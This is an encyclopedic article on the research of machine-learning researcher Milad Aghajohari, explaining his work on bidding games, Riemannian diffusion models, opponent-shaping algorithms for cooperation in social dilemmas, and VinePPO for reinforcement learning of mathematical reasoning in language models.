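# Milad Aghajohari: education, collaborators and research from 2019 to 2026

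## Education, time at Mila and first papers

Milad Aghajohari is a machine-learning researcher whose published work begins in 2019. Most of it concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. Most of it also comes from Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal, where Aghajohari worked with Aaron Courville. Courville is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and a founding member of Mila, according to Mila's *Aaron Courville*. The Montreal papers are mainly about algorithms that help self-interested agents learn to cooperate and, from 2024, reinforcement learning for language models that reason step by step. The earliest papers cover auctions played on graphs, a forecasting competition, and generative models for data on curved surfaces.

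Most dates in Aghajohari's career come from the title pages of papers. *Determinacy in Discrete-Bidding Infinite-Duration Games* (Aghajohari, Avni and Henzinger, 2019), which first circulated in May 2019, gives Aghajohari's affiliation as Sharif University of Technology in Iran, as does the journal version of February 2021. By August 2022, a new paper gives an address at the Université de Montréal. Aghajohari wrote a thesis there in 2023, *Differentiable Best Response Shaping*, which led to Best Response Shaping, a method for training cooperative agents. Aghajohari's homepage, *Milad Aghajohari*, whose latest news item dates from December 2024, lists Mila as the only affiliation. Mila's directory listed Aghajohari under the label "Alumni" by January 2026 and still did in November 2026.

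Neither the directory nor the homepage gives a degree, a supervisor, a year of entry to Mila or a present employer for Aghajohari. The Sharif affiliation is listed without a degree, and the 2022 address shows only that Aghajohari had reached Montreal by then. Courville's name appears on paper after paper, which makes supervision likely but doesn't confirm it. It is unclear whether the 2023 thesis was for a master's degree and whether a doctorate ever followed. The bibliography page *Milad Aghajohari* lists twelve papers from 2019 to 2025 and no doctoral thesis, but it also omits the 2023 thesis, so it is weak evidence that there was no doctorate. "Alumni" would fit either a finished doctorate or a departure without one.

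### Why self-interested learners defect

The cooperation papers all start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a general-sum game because the total payoff varies from cell to cell, between 2 and 6. The players' interests only partly conflict, so both can gain or both can lose, unlike in chess or poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The game is also a social dilemma, because each player does better by acting selfishly but both do worse if both act that way.

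Now let each player be a small learning program. Its policy is the rule by which it picks its next action. In real systems that rule is usually a neural network, but here a single number will do: Player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and Player 2 with probability $q$. The value of a situation is the total future reward a player can expect from it. For Player 1, in a game of one round, that comes to

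$$V = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average. If both players toss a fair coin, cooperating earns Player 1 an average of 1.5 and defecting earns 3. The policy's average, called its value, is 2.25, so defection has an advantage of +0.75 and cooperation has −0.75. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so both programs start to defect more.

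The slope of $V$ with respect to $p$ is $-(1+q)$, which is negative whatever Player 2 does, so Player 1 always gains by cooperating a little less. The slope is steepest when Player 2 always cooperates. The same holds for Player 2, so both players end up at $p = q = 0$ and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both always cooperated.

Repeating the game should help, because a player who remembers the last round can answer defection with defection. Against such a player, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while constant cooperation earns 3 every round. Game theorists have long known that cooperative equilibria exist in the repeated game, but standard learners mostly fail to find them. Two independent learners "almost invariably fail to cooperate", according to the LessWrong post *opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*. Zhou,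 Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, describe the same tendency in even the simplest social dilemmas. This happens because each learner treats the other's current behaviour as a fixed part of its environment. Early in training neither policy reciprocates, so defection has no later penalty, and both learners stop cooperating before reciprocity might have benefited them. Aghajohari sums up the state of general-sum games as "Naive RL fails badly".

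### Bidding games

Aghajohari's first paper is about games in which one player wins and the other loses, so the players have no reason to cooperate. The co-authors, Guy Avni and Thomas Henzinger, were both at IST Austria. The names are listed alphabetically, so Aghajohari's first place isn't evidence of who did what. The paper appeared at CONCUR 2019, a conference on concurrency theory, and in the journal *Logical Methods in Computer Science* in February 2021.

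It is about a family of games in which two players endlessly move a token around a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows. In the simplest version, Player 1 wins if the token ever reaches a target vertex, and Player 2 wins if it never does. Computer scientists use such games to model a program that never halts and must work even if its environment behaves in the worst possible way. A winning strategy for the program is then a correct design. In a bidding game, the players hold an auction before every move. Each has a budget, both bid at the same time, and the higher bidder pays the bid to the other player and moves the token.

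Earlier theory mostly allowed arbitrarily small bids. This gives clean results, in particular a threshold budget at each vertex, above which Player 1 can force a win and below which Player 2 can. But the winning strategies need bids exponentially smaller than a player's surplus, which can't be made in whole cents. One motivating example in Aghajohari and colleagues' paper is a car in which the cruise control issues a command to accelerate while the traffic-light recogniser issues one to stop. Bids could express how critical each command is, but only if the number of levels stays small, so the paper restricts budgets and bids to whole numbers. Ties, which the older theory could largely ignore, then become a central part of the game.

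The obvious rule for ties is to alternate. One player holds the advantage, wins the next tie, and then hands the advantage over. The paper's counterexample to this rule starts with one coin each and the advantage with Player 2. If Player 1 wins the first auction, the token goes straight to the target. If both bid 1, the bids tie and Player 2 wins, pays the coin to Player 1 and moves the token elsewhere. Player 1 now has two coins, Player 2 has none, and Player 1 will win the next tie. Only four first rounds are possible:

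| Player 1 bids | Player 2 bids | Who moves the token | Coins afterwards | Who wins the next tie | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Player 2, on the tie | 1 and 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Player 2 | 2 and 0 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Player 1, to the target | 0 and 2 | (game over) | Player 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Player 2, on the tie | 2 and 0 | Player 1 | Player 2 |

When Player 2 bids 1, the coins and the token end up in the same place whatever Player 1 bids. Only who holds the advantage differs, and that decides the game. Suppose Player 2 still holds it. With no money, Player 2 must bid 0 in the next auction. Player 1 also bids 0, which forces Player 2 to win the tie and give up the advantage. Player 1 then wins two auctions in a row with bids of 1 and reaches the target. This plan fails if Player 1 gets the advantage one round too early.

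So Player 2 wants the opening bids to match, and Player 1 wants them to differ. If Player 1 must always show the bid first, Player 2 can keep the token off the target forever. If Player 2 must show the opening bid first, Player 1 makes a different bid and wins. This is the children's game of matching pennies, where any choice loses once the opponent has seen it.

A game is *determined* if exactly one player has a winning strategy, meaning one that wins even when the opponent knows it in advance. Games in which players take turns are determined under very general conditions, but games with simultaneous moves, which include bidding games, usually are not. The main theorem is that bidding games with whole-number bids are determined if the tie-breaking rule is suitable. A coin toss is suitable, though the theorem is then about the probability of winning. So is a variant of the advantage rule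 in which the holder may let the other player win the tie and keep the advantage for later. The theorem also covers any mechanical rule that ignores whether ties have occurred. Such a rule may depend on where the token is, who won the last auction and for how much, but it may not treat a win on a tie differently from an outright win. This excludes alternation, which does treat them differently.

The proof for these mechanical rules uses a grid with Player 1's bids as rows and Player 2's as columns. Each cell contains the player who wins from there if Player 1 must always bid first. A full row of 1s is a bid that Player 1 can safely announce, and a full column of 2s is a bid that Player 2 can safely announce. In the alternating example, the rows are 2, 1 and 1, 2, so neither player has a safe bid. Now suppose that Player 1 wins ties and the rule ignores them. Bidding 3 against 3 then has the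 same consequences as bidding 3 against 2, since Player 1 pays the same, moves the token, and leaves the rule in the same state. Each row is therefore constant up to and including the diagonal, so the matching-pennies pattern cannot occur. Working down from the largest bid must produce a safe row or column, because if none has appeared by the smallest bid, the last cell completes one. Aghajohari and colleagues call this property local determinacy and prove that it implies determinacy of the whole game, first for reaching a target and then for richer goals that depend on which vertices the token visits infinitely often.

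Avni and Murra (2026), in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, explain that for two players, a technique that computes rounded averages of thresholds now improves on local determinacy by giving compact descriptions of the winning strategies and better bounds on the difficulty of finding the winner. Thresholds stop making sense with three players, because a player's own budget no longer determines whether they win. In one example, Player 1 holds 3 of 11 coins and loses to two opponents with 4 each, but wins if either opponent holds all 8. Avni and Murra returned to local determinacy, adapted it to two coalitions of any size, and proved that those games are also determined, as long as ties follow a fixed ranking of the players at each vertex.

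### Science4Cast and diffusion on curved surfaces

The next publication, *Degree-based Feature Is All You Need* (Aghajohari, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2021), describes an entry to Science4Cast, a competition to forecast which concepts in AI research would next appear together in papers. The organisers framed this as predicting new links in a network of concepts, where a concept's "degree" is the number of links it already has. The report is minor, but one of its four authors, Kamran Chitsaz, also appears in the later work on language models.

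*Riemannian Diffusion Models* (2022) is a much larger piece of work. Chin-Wei Huang is the first author, and the NeurIPS version has an asterisk beside both Huang's and Aghajohari's names, the usual mark of equal contribution. The other authors are Joey Bose, Prakash Panangaden and Courville.

A diffusion model generates data using a neural network trained to reverse a fixed process, which gradually adds random noise to real examples until nothing recognisable remains. Image generators work this way, and the noise can move each pixel value up or down freely. But an earthquake's location lies on the surface of a globe. Ordinary noise would move the point off that surface, and flattening the globe into a map first distorts distances and tears the surface somewhere.

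The remedy is to add noise only along the surface. At each instant the process draws a small random push in three dimensions and discards the part perpendicular to the surface. At the north pole, for instance, it drops the vertical component and keeps the two horizontal ones. For a point $x$ on a sphere of radius 1, multiplying the push by the matrix $I - xx^\top$ removes the perpendicular part. The point wanders over the sphere, and after long enough it is equally likely to be anywhere on it. To generate new data, the model starts from a uniformly random point and runs the process in reverse.

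Reversing it requires the *score*, the direction along the surface in which the noisy data become denser most quickly. Nobody knows the true score, since it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Huang and colleagues approach the problem from the side of likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to real examples. They cannot compute it exactly, so they derive a lower bound and train the model to push the bound up. On the sphere the bound takes a simple form, in which $a$ is the network's output, an arrow along the surface at each point and time:

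$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \text{constant} - \int_0^T \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|a\|^2 + \nabla\cdot a\right] ds.$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot a$ measures how much the arrows spread out around a point. No true score appears in the formula, yet maximising it teaches the network the score. Let $q$ be the density of the noisy data at one moment. A sphere has no edge, so integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\cdot a] = -\mathbb{E}[a\cdot\nabla\log q]$ when one averages over the data. Completing the square turns the bracket into

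$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|a - \nabla\log q\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\log q\|^2.$$

The second term does not depend on the network, so training reduces only the squared distance between the network's arrows and the true score. Reducing this distance is called "score matching". The paper proves the equivalence for curved spaces in general and for a family of noising processes.

Much of the rest of the paper is about reducing the computation this requires, especially for the divergence. An earlier method needed a formula for the nearest point on the surface, which is hard to obtain for some spaces. Huang and colleagues avoid that formula by projecting random vectors onto the surface's tangent directions. They also learn which moments of the noising process to sample most often, which made the training signal less noisy and sped up learning on the earthquake data.

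The main test used the locations of natural disasters. The closest competitor was a concurrent method from *Riemannian Score-Based Generative Modelling* (De Bortoli, Mathieu and colleagues, 2022). Scores are negative log-likelihoods on held-out events (lower is better), with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Events (number in dataset) | De Bortoli and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
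| Volcanic eruptions (827) | −5.56 ± 0.26 | −6.61 ± 0.97 |
| Earthquakes (6,120) | −0.21 ± 0.03 | −0.40 ± 0.05 |
| Floods (4,875) | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Fires (12,809) | −1.24 ± 0.07 | −1.38 ± 0.05 |

The new method had the best average on all four datasets, which made it the state of the art in 2022. Its lead is convincing for earthquakes and fires, but for volcanoes and floods it is about as large as the spread between runs. The competing method's figures come from its own paper, not from a rerun under identical conditions.

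A second set of tests used the angles at which protein and RNA backbones twist. Because angles wrap around, two of them form the surface of a doughnut, and the seven that describe a unit of RNA form its seven-dimensional analogue. On the four protein datasets, the model beat a mixture of 4,096 simple distributions by 0.10 to 0.15. On RNA the gap was much larger, −3.70 against 4.08. This suggests that the model's advantage grows with the number of dimensions, but the mixture was the only baseline, and a weak one. Seven dimensions is also few, and in the checklist that accompanies the paper, Huang and colleagues warn that their numerical choices may not carry over to higher-dimensional problems "out of the box". *Total Variation Rates for Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026), a theoretical study of a related family of generative models, cites the paper.

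## Learning to cooperate in games, 2023 to 2025

Ordinary learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma because each treats the other's behaviour as fixed. Between 2023 and 2025 Aghajohari co-wrote four papers on opponent shaping, which avoids this mistake by having an agent take into account how its own behaviour changes what the other player learns or does. The aim is an agent that cooperates with cooperators without letting selfish players exploit it. Tit-for-tat, the classic example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tim Cooijmans and Courville are co-authors of all four papers and Juan Agustin Duque of the last three, all from Mila and the Université de Montréal.

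### LOLA and POLA

Jakob Foerster and colleagues started this line of work with LOLA, described in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two players' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ the values the players expect. An ordinary learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent first imagines that the opponent takes one ordinary learning step, and then maximises

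$$V^1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The imagined step depends on $\theta_1$, because what the opponent gains by defecting depends on how the agent reacts. LOLA differentiates through the step, which means that it calculates how a small change in $\theta_1$ would alter it. If the agent punishes defection a little more, the opponent's next step leans a little towards cooperation, and the agent gets credit for that. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learn tit-for-tat.

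Stephen Zhao and colleagues introduced POLA in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022). POLA penalises changes in a policy's behaviour rather than in its parameters, so it does not depend, as LOLA does, on how the policy is parameterised. This made it possible to train neural networks that reciprocate in a more complex game.

Both methods look only a few learning steps ahead. In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues froze trained POLA agents and let an opponent optimise against them for much longer, and the opponent learned to exploit them. LOLA has a second flaw, which *COLA* (2022) calls inconsistency. A LOLA agent treats its opponent as an ordinary learner, and this assumption is false when the opponent also uses LOLA.

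### Looking further ahead

Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, replaced the imagined step with the whole future course of learning. They treat learning as a game of its own, in which the position is the pair of current policies, $x$, and each update is a move. The "meta-value" of a position is what the players earn now plus what they will earn after each later update, with distant updates counting for less:

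$$V(x)=f(x)+\gamma V(x'), \qquad x'=x+\alpha\bar\nabla V(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ gives the expected returns, $\gamma$ sets how much the future counts, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The symbol $\bar\nabla$ means that each player does gradient ascent on their own meta-value. Because $V$ also determines the next update, the players' forecast of how everyone learns matches how everyone actually learns, which removes LOLA's inconsistency.

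The equation cannot be solved directly, so a neural network approximates $V$. The network first guides a series of policy updates. Training then adjusts the network so that its prediction at each point matches the return there plus the discounted prediction at the next point.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation scores −1 a round and mutual defection −2. The method scored −0.55 against an ordinary learner, which scored −2.00. This is extortion, meaning that the agent defects as often as it can while still making cooperation the opponent's best reply. Against a copy of itself the method scored −1.05, close to full cooperation, and against LOLA it did slightly worse than its opponent, scoring −1.15 to LOLA's −1.03.

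The method needs access to the opponent's parameters, and the network that predicts $V$ takes both players' complete policies as input. A policy in these games is five numbers, while a neural-network policy has thousands or more. Cooijmans and colleagues name this as the method's main weakness.

### Training against a best response

Best Response Shaping, which grew out of Aghajohari's 2023 thesis, trains an agent to do as well as possible against an opponent that plays its best response, the policy that earns the opponent the most against that agent. The method uses this end point of the opponent's learning instead of predicting the steps that lead to it.

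Computing a new best response after every change to the agent would take far too long, so Aghajohari and colleagues train a single network, the "detective", to approximate best responses to many agents. They train it against the last 512 versions of the agent, adding a little noise to each version's parameters for variety.

The detective needs to know which agent it is facing, and it finds out by a form of question answering. For each action open to it, the detective simulates 16 continuations of the game, each four steps long. It takes that action first and then moves at random, while the agent follows its real policy. The average return for each action goes into the detective's network. If the agent punishes theft, stealing gets a low number. This summary stays small however large the agent's network is, and it changes smoothly with the agent's policy, so the agent can differentiate through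 the detective's choices:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R^1\sum_t\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_{\theta_1}\log\pi_2(b_t\mid\pi_1,s_t)\big)\Big].$$

$R^1$ is the agent's total reward, $s_t$ is the state of the game, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the moves of the agent and the detective. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second changes the agent so that the detective more often makes moves that are good for the agent. A further update trains the agent against itself.

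The main test was the Coin Game, a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma. A red and a blue player move around a 3×3 grid on which coins of either colour appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but loses points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Both do best if each collects only their own colour. The table gives average returns and includes a player that always cooperates for comparison.

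| Opponent | Best Response Shaping | POLA | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Always defect | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

The third opponent used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations against the agent before each move to approximate a best response. It always cooperated with the new agents but sometimes defected against POLA agents, earning more than it would have by always cooperating.

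This test favors the new agents because it resembles their training, but it is sensible if real opponents will keep learning. POLA does better against constant defection. When the two kinds of agent met, POLA defected on a cooperating opponent 950 times, and the new agents retaliated on the next turn in 84% of cases. The new agents defected on a cooperating POLA agent only 72 times, and POLA retaliated in 31% of cases. POLA's six training runs also varied widely, with some producing agents that exploited others and some producing agents that were easily exploited, so its averages don't represent a typical agent.

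### Influencing the opponent's choices

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, dispense with the detective. They model the opponent with a simple formula based on its Q-values. The Q-value $Q^2(s,b)$ is the total future reward that the opponent expects after taking action $b$ in situation $s$. LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses better actions more often, in the proportions

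$$\hat\pi_2(b\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{Q^2(s,b')}}.$$

The agent cannot change the opponent's parameters, but it can change the opponent's Q-values. If both players start by moving at random and the agent then defects more often after the opponent defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, and according to the formula the opponent will do it less. In the same way, the agent can make the opponent cooperate more by rewarding cooperation. The agent estimates these effects from games it has already played, so it doesn't need to simulate the opponent's learning steps.

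In the Coin Game, LOQA agents earned about 0.3 against themselves and −0.05 against agents that always defected, so they cooperated nearly as well as the Best Response Shaping agents and resisted defectors nearly as well as POLA. Aghajohari and colleagues report that LOQA trained for two hours on one A100 graphics processor, compared with eight hours for POLA. Their appendix gives 15 minutes for LOQA's Coin Game runs, so LOQA trained at least four times as fast as POLA and may have been much faster.

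The gap widened on bigger grids, where retaliating takes several moves and agents seldom discover it through random play. Every LOQA run met the strictest standard on grids up to 6×6, and two of three did at 7×7. No run of POLA or M-FOS, another earlier method, met it above 3×3. However, POLA and M-FOS ran with their published settings throughout, and retuning might have improved their results.

### Advantage Alignment

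*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduced opponent shaping to a single extra term in a standard algorithm. Duque and Aghajohari are equal first authors, and ICLR 2025 selected the paper for an oral presentation.

The derivation starts from LOQA's model, with Q-values multiplied by a constant $\beta$. LOQA's update multiplies the agent's advantage at each step by the slope of the log-probability of the opponent's move. If one ignores the denominator in the formula above, that slope is just $\beta$ times the slope of $Q^2$. The agent affects $Q^2$ only through its own later moves. By a standard result, the effect of each such move is the opponent's advantage at that step times the slope of the log-probability of the agent's move. Collecting the terms for each move gives ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified advantage:

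$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

$A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two players' advantages at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The sum measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far. The agent gets extra credit for moves that help the opponent if the game has gone well, and for moves that hurt the opponent if it has gone badly.

The second round of a prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Let both players toss fair coins in every round, with the payoffs used earlier, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Cooperating in round two then has an advantage of −0.75 for the agent. For the opponent it has an advantage of +1.75, since the opponent's average payoff rises from 2.25 to 4. If both players cooperated in round one, the agent earned 3, which is 0.75 above average. The modified advantage of cooperating again is therefore

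$$-0.75+0.9\times(0.9\times0.75)\times1.75\approx+0.31.$$

The same calculation for each possible first round gives:

| Round one | Agent's advantage in round one | Modified advantage of cooperating in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +0.75 | +0.31 |
| Only the opponent cooperates | +2.75 | +3.15 |
| Only the agent cooperates | −2.25 | −3.94 |
| Both defect | −1.25 | −2.52 |

The agent becomes more cooperative exactly when the opponent has just cooperated, which is tit-for-tat. An ordinary learner would have −0.75 in every row. If $\beta$ is below about 0.7, the first row turns negative and mutual cooperation breaks down. Trained agents in Duque and colleagues' experiments also ended up close to tit-for-tat.

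The paper also proves that LOQA and LOLA perform Advantage Alignment implicitly. LOQA's update is almost identical to Advantage Alignment's, except that it keeps a denominator that Advantage Alignment drops. This multiplies each past advantage by the estimated probability that the opponent would have chosen a different action.

The proof for LOLA approximates LOLA's objective to first order, so the shaping term becomes a product of two slopes, which describe how the opponent's parameters affect each player's value. Each slope is a sum of advantages, so their product contains products of the agent's and the opponent's advantages, though paired across time differently. The unwanted cross-terms disappear only if the slopes of the opponent's log-probabilities, one for each action in each situation, are all perpendicular and of length one. No policy can satisfy this exactly, because probabilities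 must sum to 1, so raising one lowers others and the slopes can't be independent. The theorem is good evidence that the two algorithms share a mechanism, but it doesn't make them equivalent in practice.

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment performed about as well as LOQA. Unlike LOQA, it handles continuous actions, which Duque and colleagues tested in a modified Negotiation Game. Two players each bid between 0 and 5 for every item, and each item is worth 5 to one player and 1 to the other. A player who bids $p$ against $q$ for an item worth $v$ earns $pv/\max(5,p+q)$. With two items, one preferred by each player, each earns 3 if both bid 5 for everything. If both cooperate by bidding 5 for their preferred item and 1 for the other, each earns 4.33. But a player who bids 5 for everything against a cooperator earns 4.67 and leaves the cooperator 2.67, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

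Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to bid high for everything. PPO agents that shared their rewards cooperated, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted agents that always defected. Against an agent that always defected, one that always cooperated scored 0.25, about a sixth less than the 0.30 scored by another constant defector. Training was unstable, and the scores come from each run's best checkpoint rather than its last.

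The largest test was Commons Harvest, in which seven players eat apples that stop growing back if a patch is emptied. The best of ten training runs scored 1.63, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1. No baseline scored above 0.94. The agents' behavior again depended on the weight $\beta$. At 0.5, the agents became greedy in most runs. At 1, they guarded their own bushes, and at 2, they shared the apples sustainably but were easy to exploit.

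### What the methods assume

| Method | What it needs to know about the opponent | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Parameters (or a model fitted to its play), rewards and learning rule | Repeated two-action games, Coin Game |
| Meta-Value Learning | Parameters | Repeated two-action games and a toy game |
| Best Response Shaping | Rewards, to train the detective | Prisoner's dilemma, 3×3 Coin Game |
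| LOQA | Q-values, or an estimate of them | Prisoner's dilemma, Coin Game up to 7×7 |
| Advantage Alignment | Rewards, to estimate its advantages | The above on a 3×3 grid, Negotiation Game, Commons Harvest |

The later methods no longer need the opponent's parameters, but they still need to know the opponent's rewards. These are easy to obtain in a simulator and much harder to obtain from a rival company. In the Negotiation Game, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public because Advantage Alignment would otherwise have had an unfair edge over PPO. LOQA and Advantage Alignment also assume that the opponent responds to incentives. Neither can shape the behavior of a player that always defects, though both can learn to stop cooperating with one.

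In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari and colleagues prove that their self-play update, in a symmetric game, is equivalent to training both players on their combined reward. Without this update, their agents extorted the opponent and failed to cooperate with copies of themselves. So the agents' reciprocity comes from self-interest, but their willingness to cooperate first comes partly from an objective that isn't selfish. LOQA depends less on self-play, since removing it made the agents only somewhat less cooperative with each other.

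### Later use

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy of five companies and three investors under climate risk. Courville is a co-author, but Aghajohari is not. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing the risk. The simulator's default settings created hardly any dilemma, since even extreme incentives for green investment barely changed the outcome. The researchers therefore made mitigation spending 70 times as effective.

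In this altered economy, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, with or without green incentives. It reduced climate risk to the same minimum while spending less on mitigation. PPO agents trained on everyone's combined reward failed to find the best outcome when there were more than two companies and two investors. These results support the claim that the algorithm scales, but the 70-fold change makes them weak evidence about real climate policy.

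Duque and colleagues also suggest that an estimation error, as well as shaping, may explain some of Advantage Alignment's success. Early in training, the network that estimates value lags behind the improving policy, so the agent's past advantages look positive on average. The extra term in the formula then rewards anything that helps the other players, much as training on combined reward would. This bias fades as the estimates improve, but by then it may have steered the agents away from mutual defection.

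LOQA, Advantage Alignment and Best Response Shaping still lack an independent comparison. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to discover a shaping rule that, once trained, needs only the agent's own experience and payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it drove an ordinary learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds while cooperating in only 16% itself, yet copies of it almost always cooperated with each other. In the Coin Game, the rule was practically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments against several earlier methods, but they excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment, which did not pass their reproduction checks, and did not include Best Response Shaping. The new rule placed first overall, but this doesn't show whether it beats any of the three.

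## Reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, five months after LOQA appeared at ICLR, Aghajohari and a partly new group of co-authors released a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems. Aghajohari also continued the games research. Mila's publication list for Aghajohari dates Advantage Alignment to January 2025, the conference version of the mathematics paper to April 2025, and another paper on cooperation to November 2026.

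The closest new collaborator was Amirhossein Kazemnejad of Mila, an equal first author with Aghajohari on both main papers about reasoning. Siva Reddy (Mila, McGill University and ServiceNow Research), Alessandro Sordoni (Mila and Microsoft Research) and Courville co-authored both papers. Kamran Chitsaz, who had worked with Aghajohari on the Science4Cast entry in 2021, co-authored the second.

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Its context is the text it can read when it produces the next token. Reasoning models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To train one by reinforcement learning, researchers treat the model as the policy and each token as an action. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

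This setup has two drawbacks. With a single reward at the end, it is hard to tell which steps earned it, a problem known as credit assignment and the subject of the 2024 paper. Long chains of thought also take a lot of computation to generate, which a 2025 paper addresses.

### VinePPO and credit assignment

PPO, the algorithm that learned to bid high for everything in the Negotiation Game, handles credit assignment with a second neural network called a value network. This network reads a partial solution and predicts the reward. Since the reward is 1 or 0, the value of a partial solution $s_t$ is the chance that the model will go on to answer correctly. In the simplest case, the advantage of the next step is the change in that chance:

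$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

PPO then adjusts the probability of each token according to its advantage, but limits how much a single update can change that probability. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the value network takes up another 112 gigabytes of memory during training.

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use a value network. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, $(R-\mu)/\sigma$, where $R$ is the answer's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO therefore does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer.

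In *VinePPO*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the accuracy of value networks. They took partial solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, had the model finish each one 256 times, and used the share of correct answers as the true value. They also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance (one in five). Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that the network memorises typical openings and performs poorly on later steps, which vary more.

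The network had seemed accurate by a standard measure, since its predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. This is probably because a network can score well just by telling easy problems from hard ones, but that doesn't help it choose between two ways of continuing the same problem.

VinePPO has the language model finish the solution several times (nine by default) from each step, and uses the share of correct answers as that step's value in place of the network's prediction. This works because a language model can restart from any point in a solution by reading the text up to there. The detective in Best Response Shaping used simulated continuations in much the same way.

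Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. The success counts below are made up.

| Solution so far | Correct answers in nine restarts | Advantage of the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 3 | |
| Restates the question | 3 | 0 |
| Adds the 50 multiples of 2 to the 33 multiples of 3 and notes that the 16 multiples of 6 count twice | 8 | +0.56 |
| Starts listing all the numbers as a check | 6 | −0.22 |
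| Answers 67, which is correct | (finished) | +0.33 |

VinePPO gives most of the credit to the step that identifies the double counting, and it discourages the risky listing. If three of the nine answers in a group were correct, GRPO would give every token of this solution, including the listing, an advantage of +1.41. VinePPO can also reward a good step in a solution that ends with a wrong answer.

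Nine restarts give a noisy estimate, and a drop from 8 to 6 could easily be due to chance. But the estimates are right on average, so much of the noise cancels over many problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues also counted how often each method's estimate came within 0.05 of the true value. VinePPO's estimates did so for 70% to 90% of steps, while the value network's started low and rose to 65%. VinePPO's accurate estimates must come mostly from steps after which a correct answer was nearly certain or nearly impossible. If the true chance is one half, nine restarts can't give an estimate within 0.05 of it, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9.

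The main experiments trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
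| RhoMath, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeekMath, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

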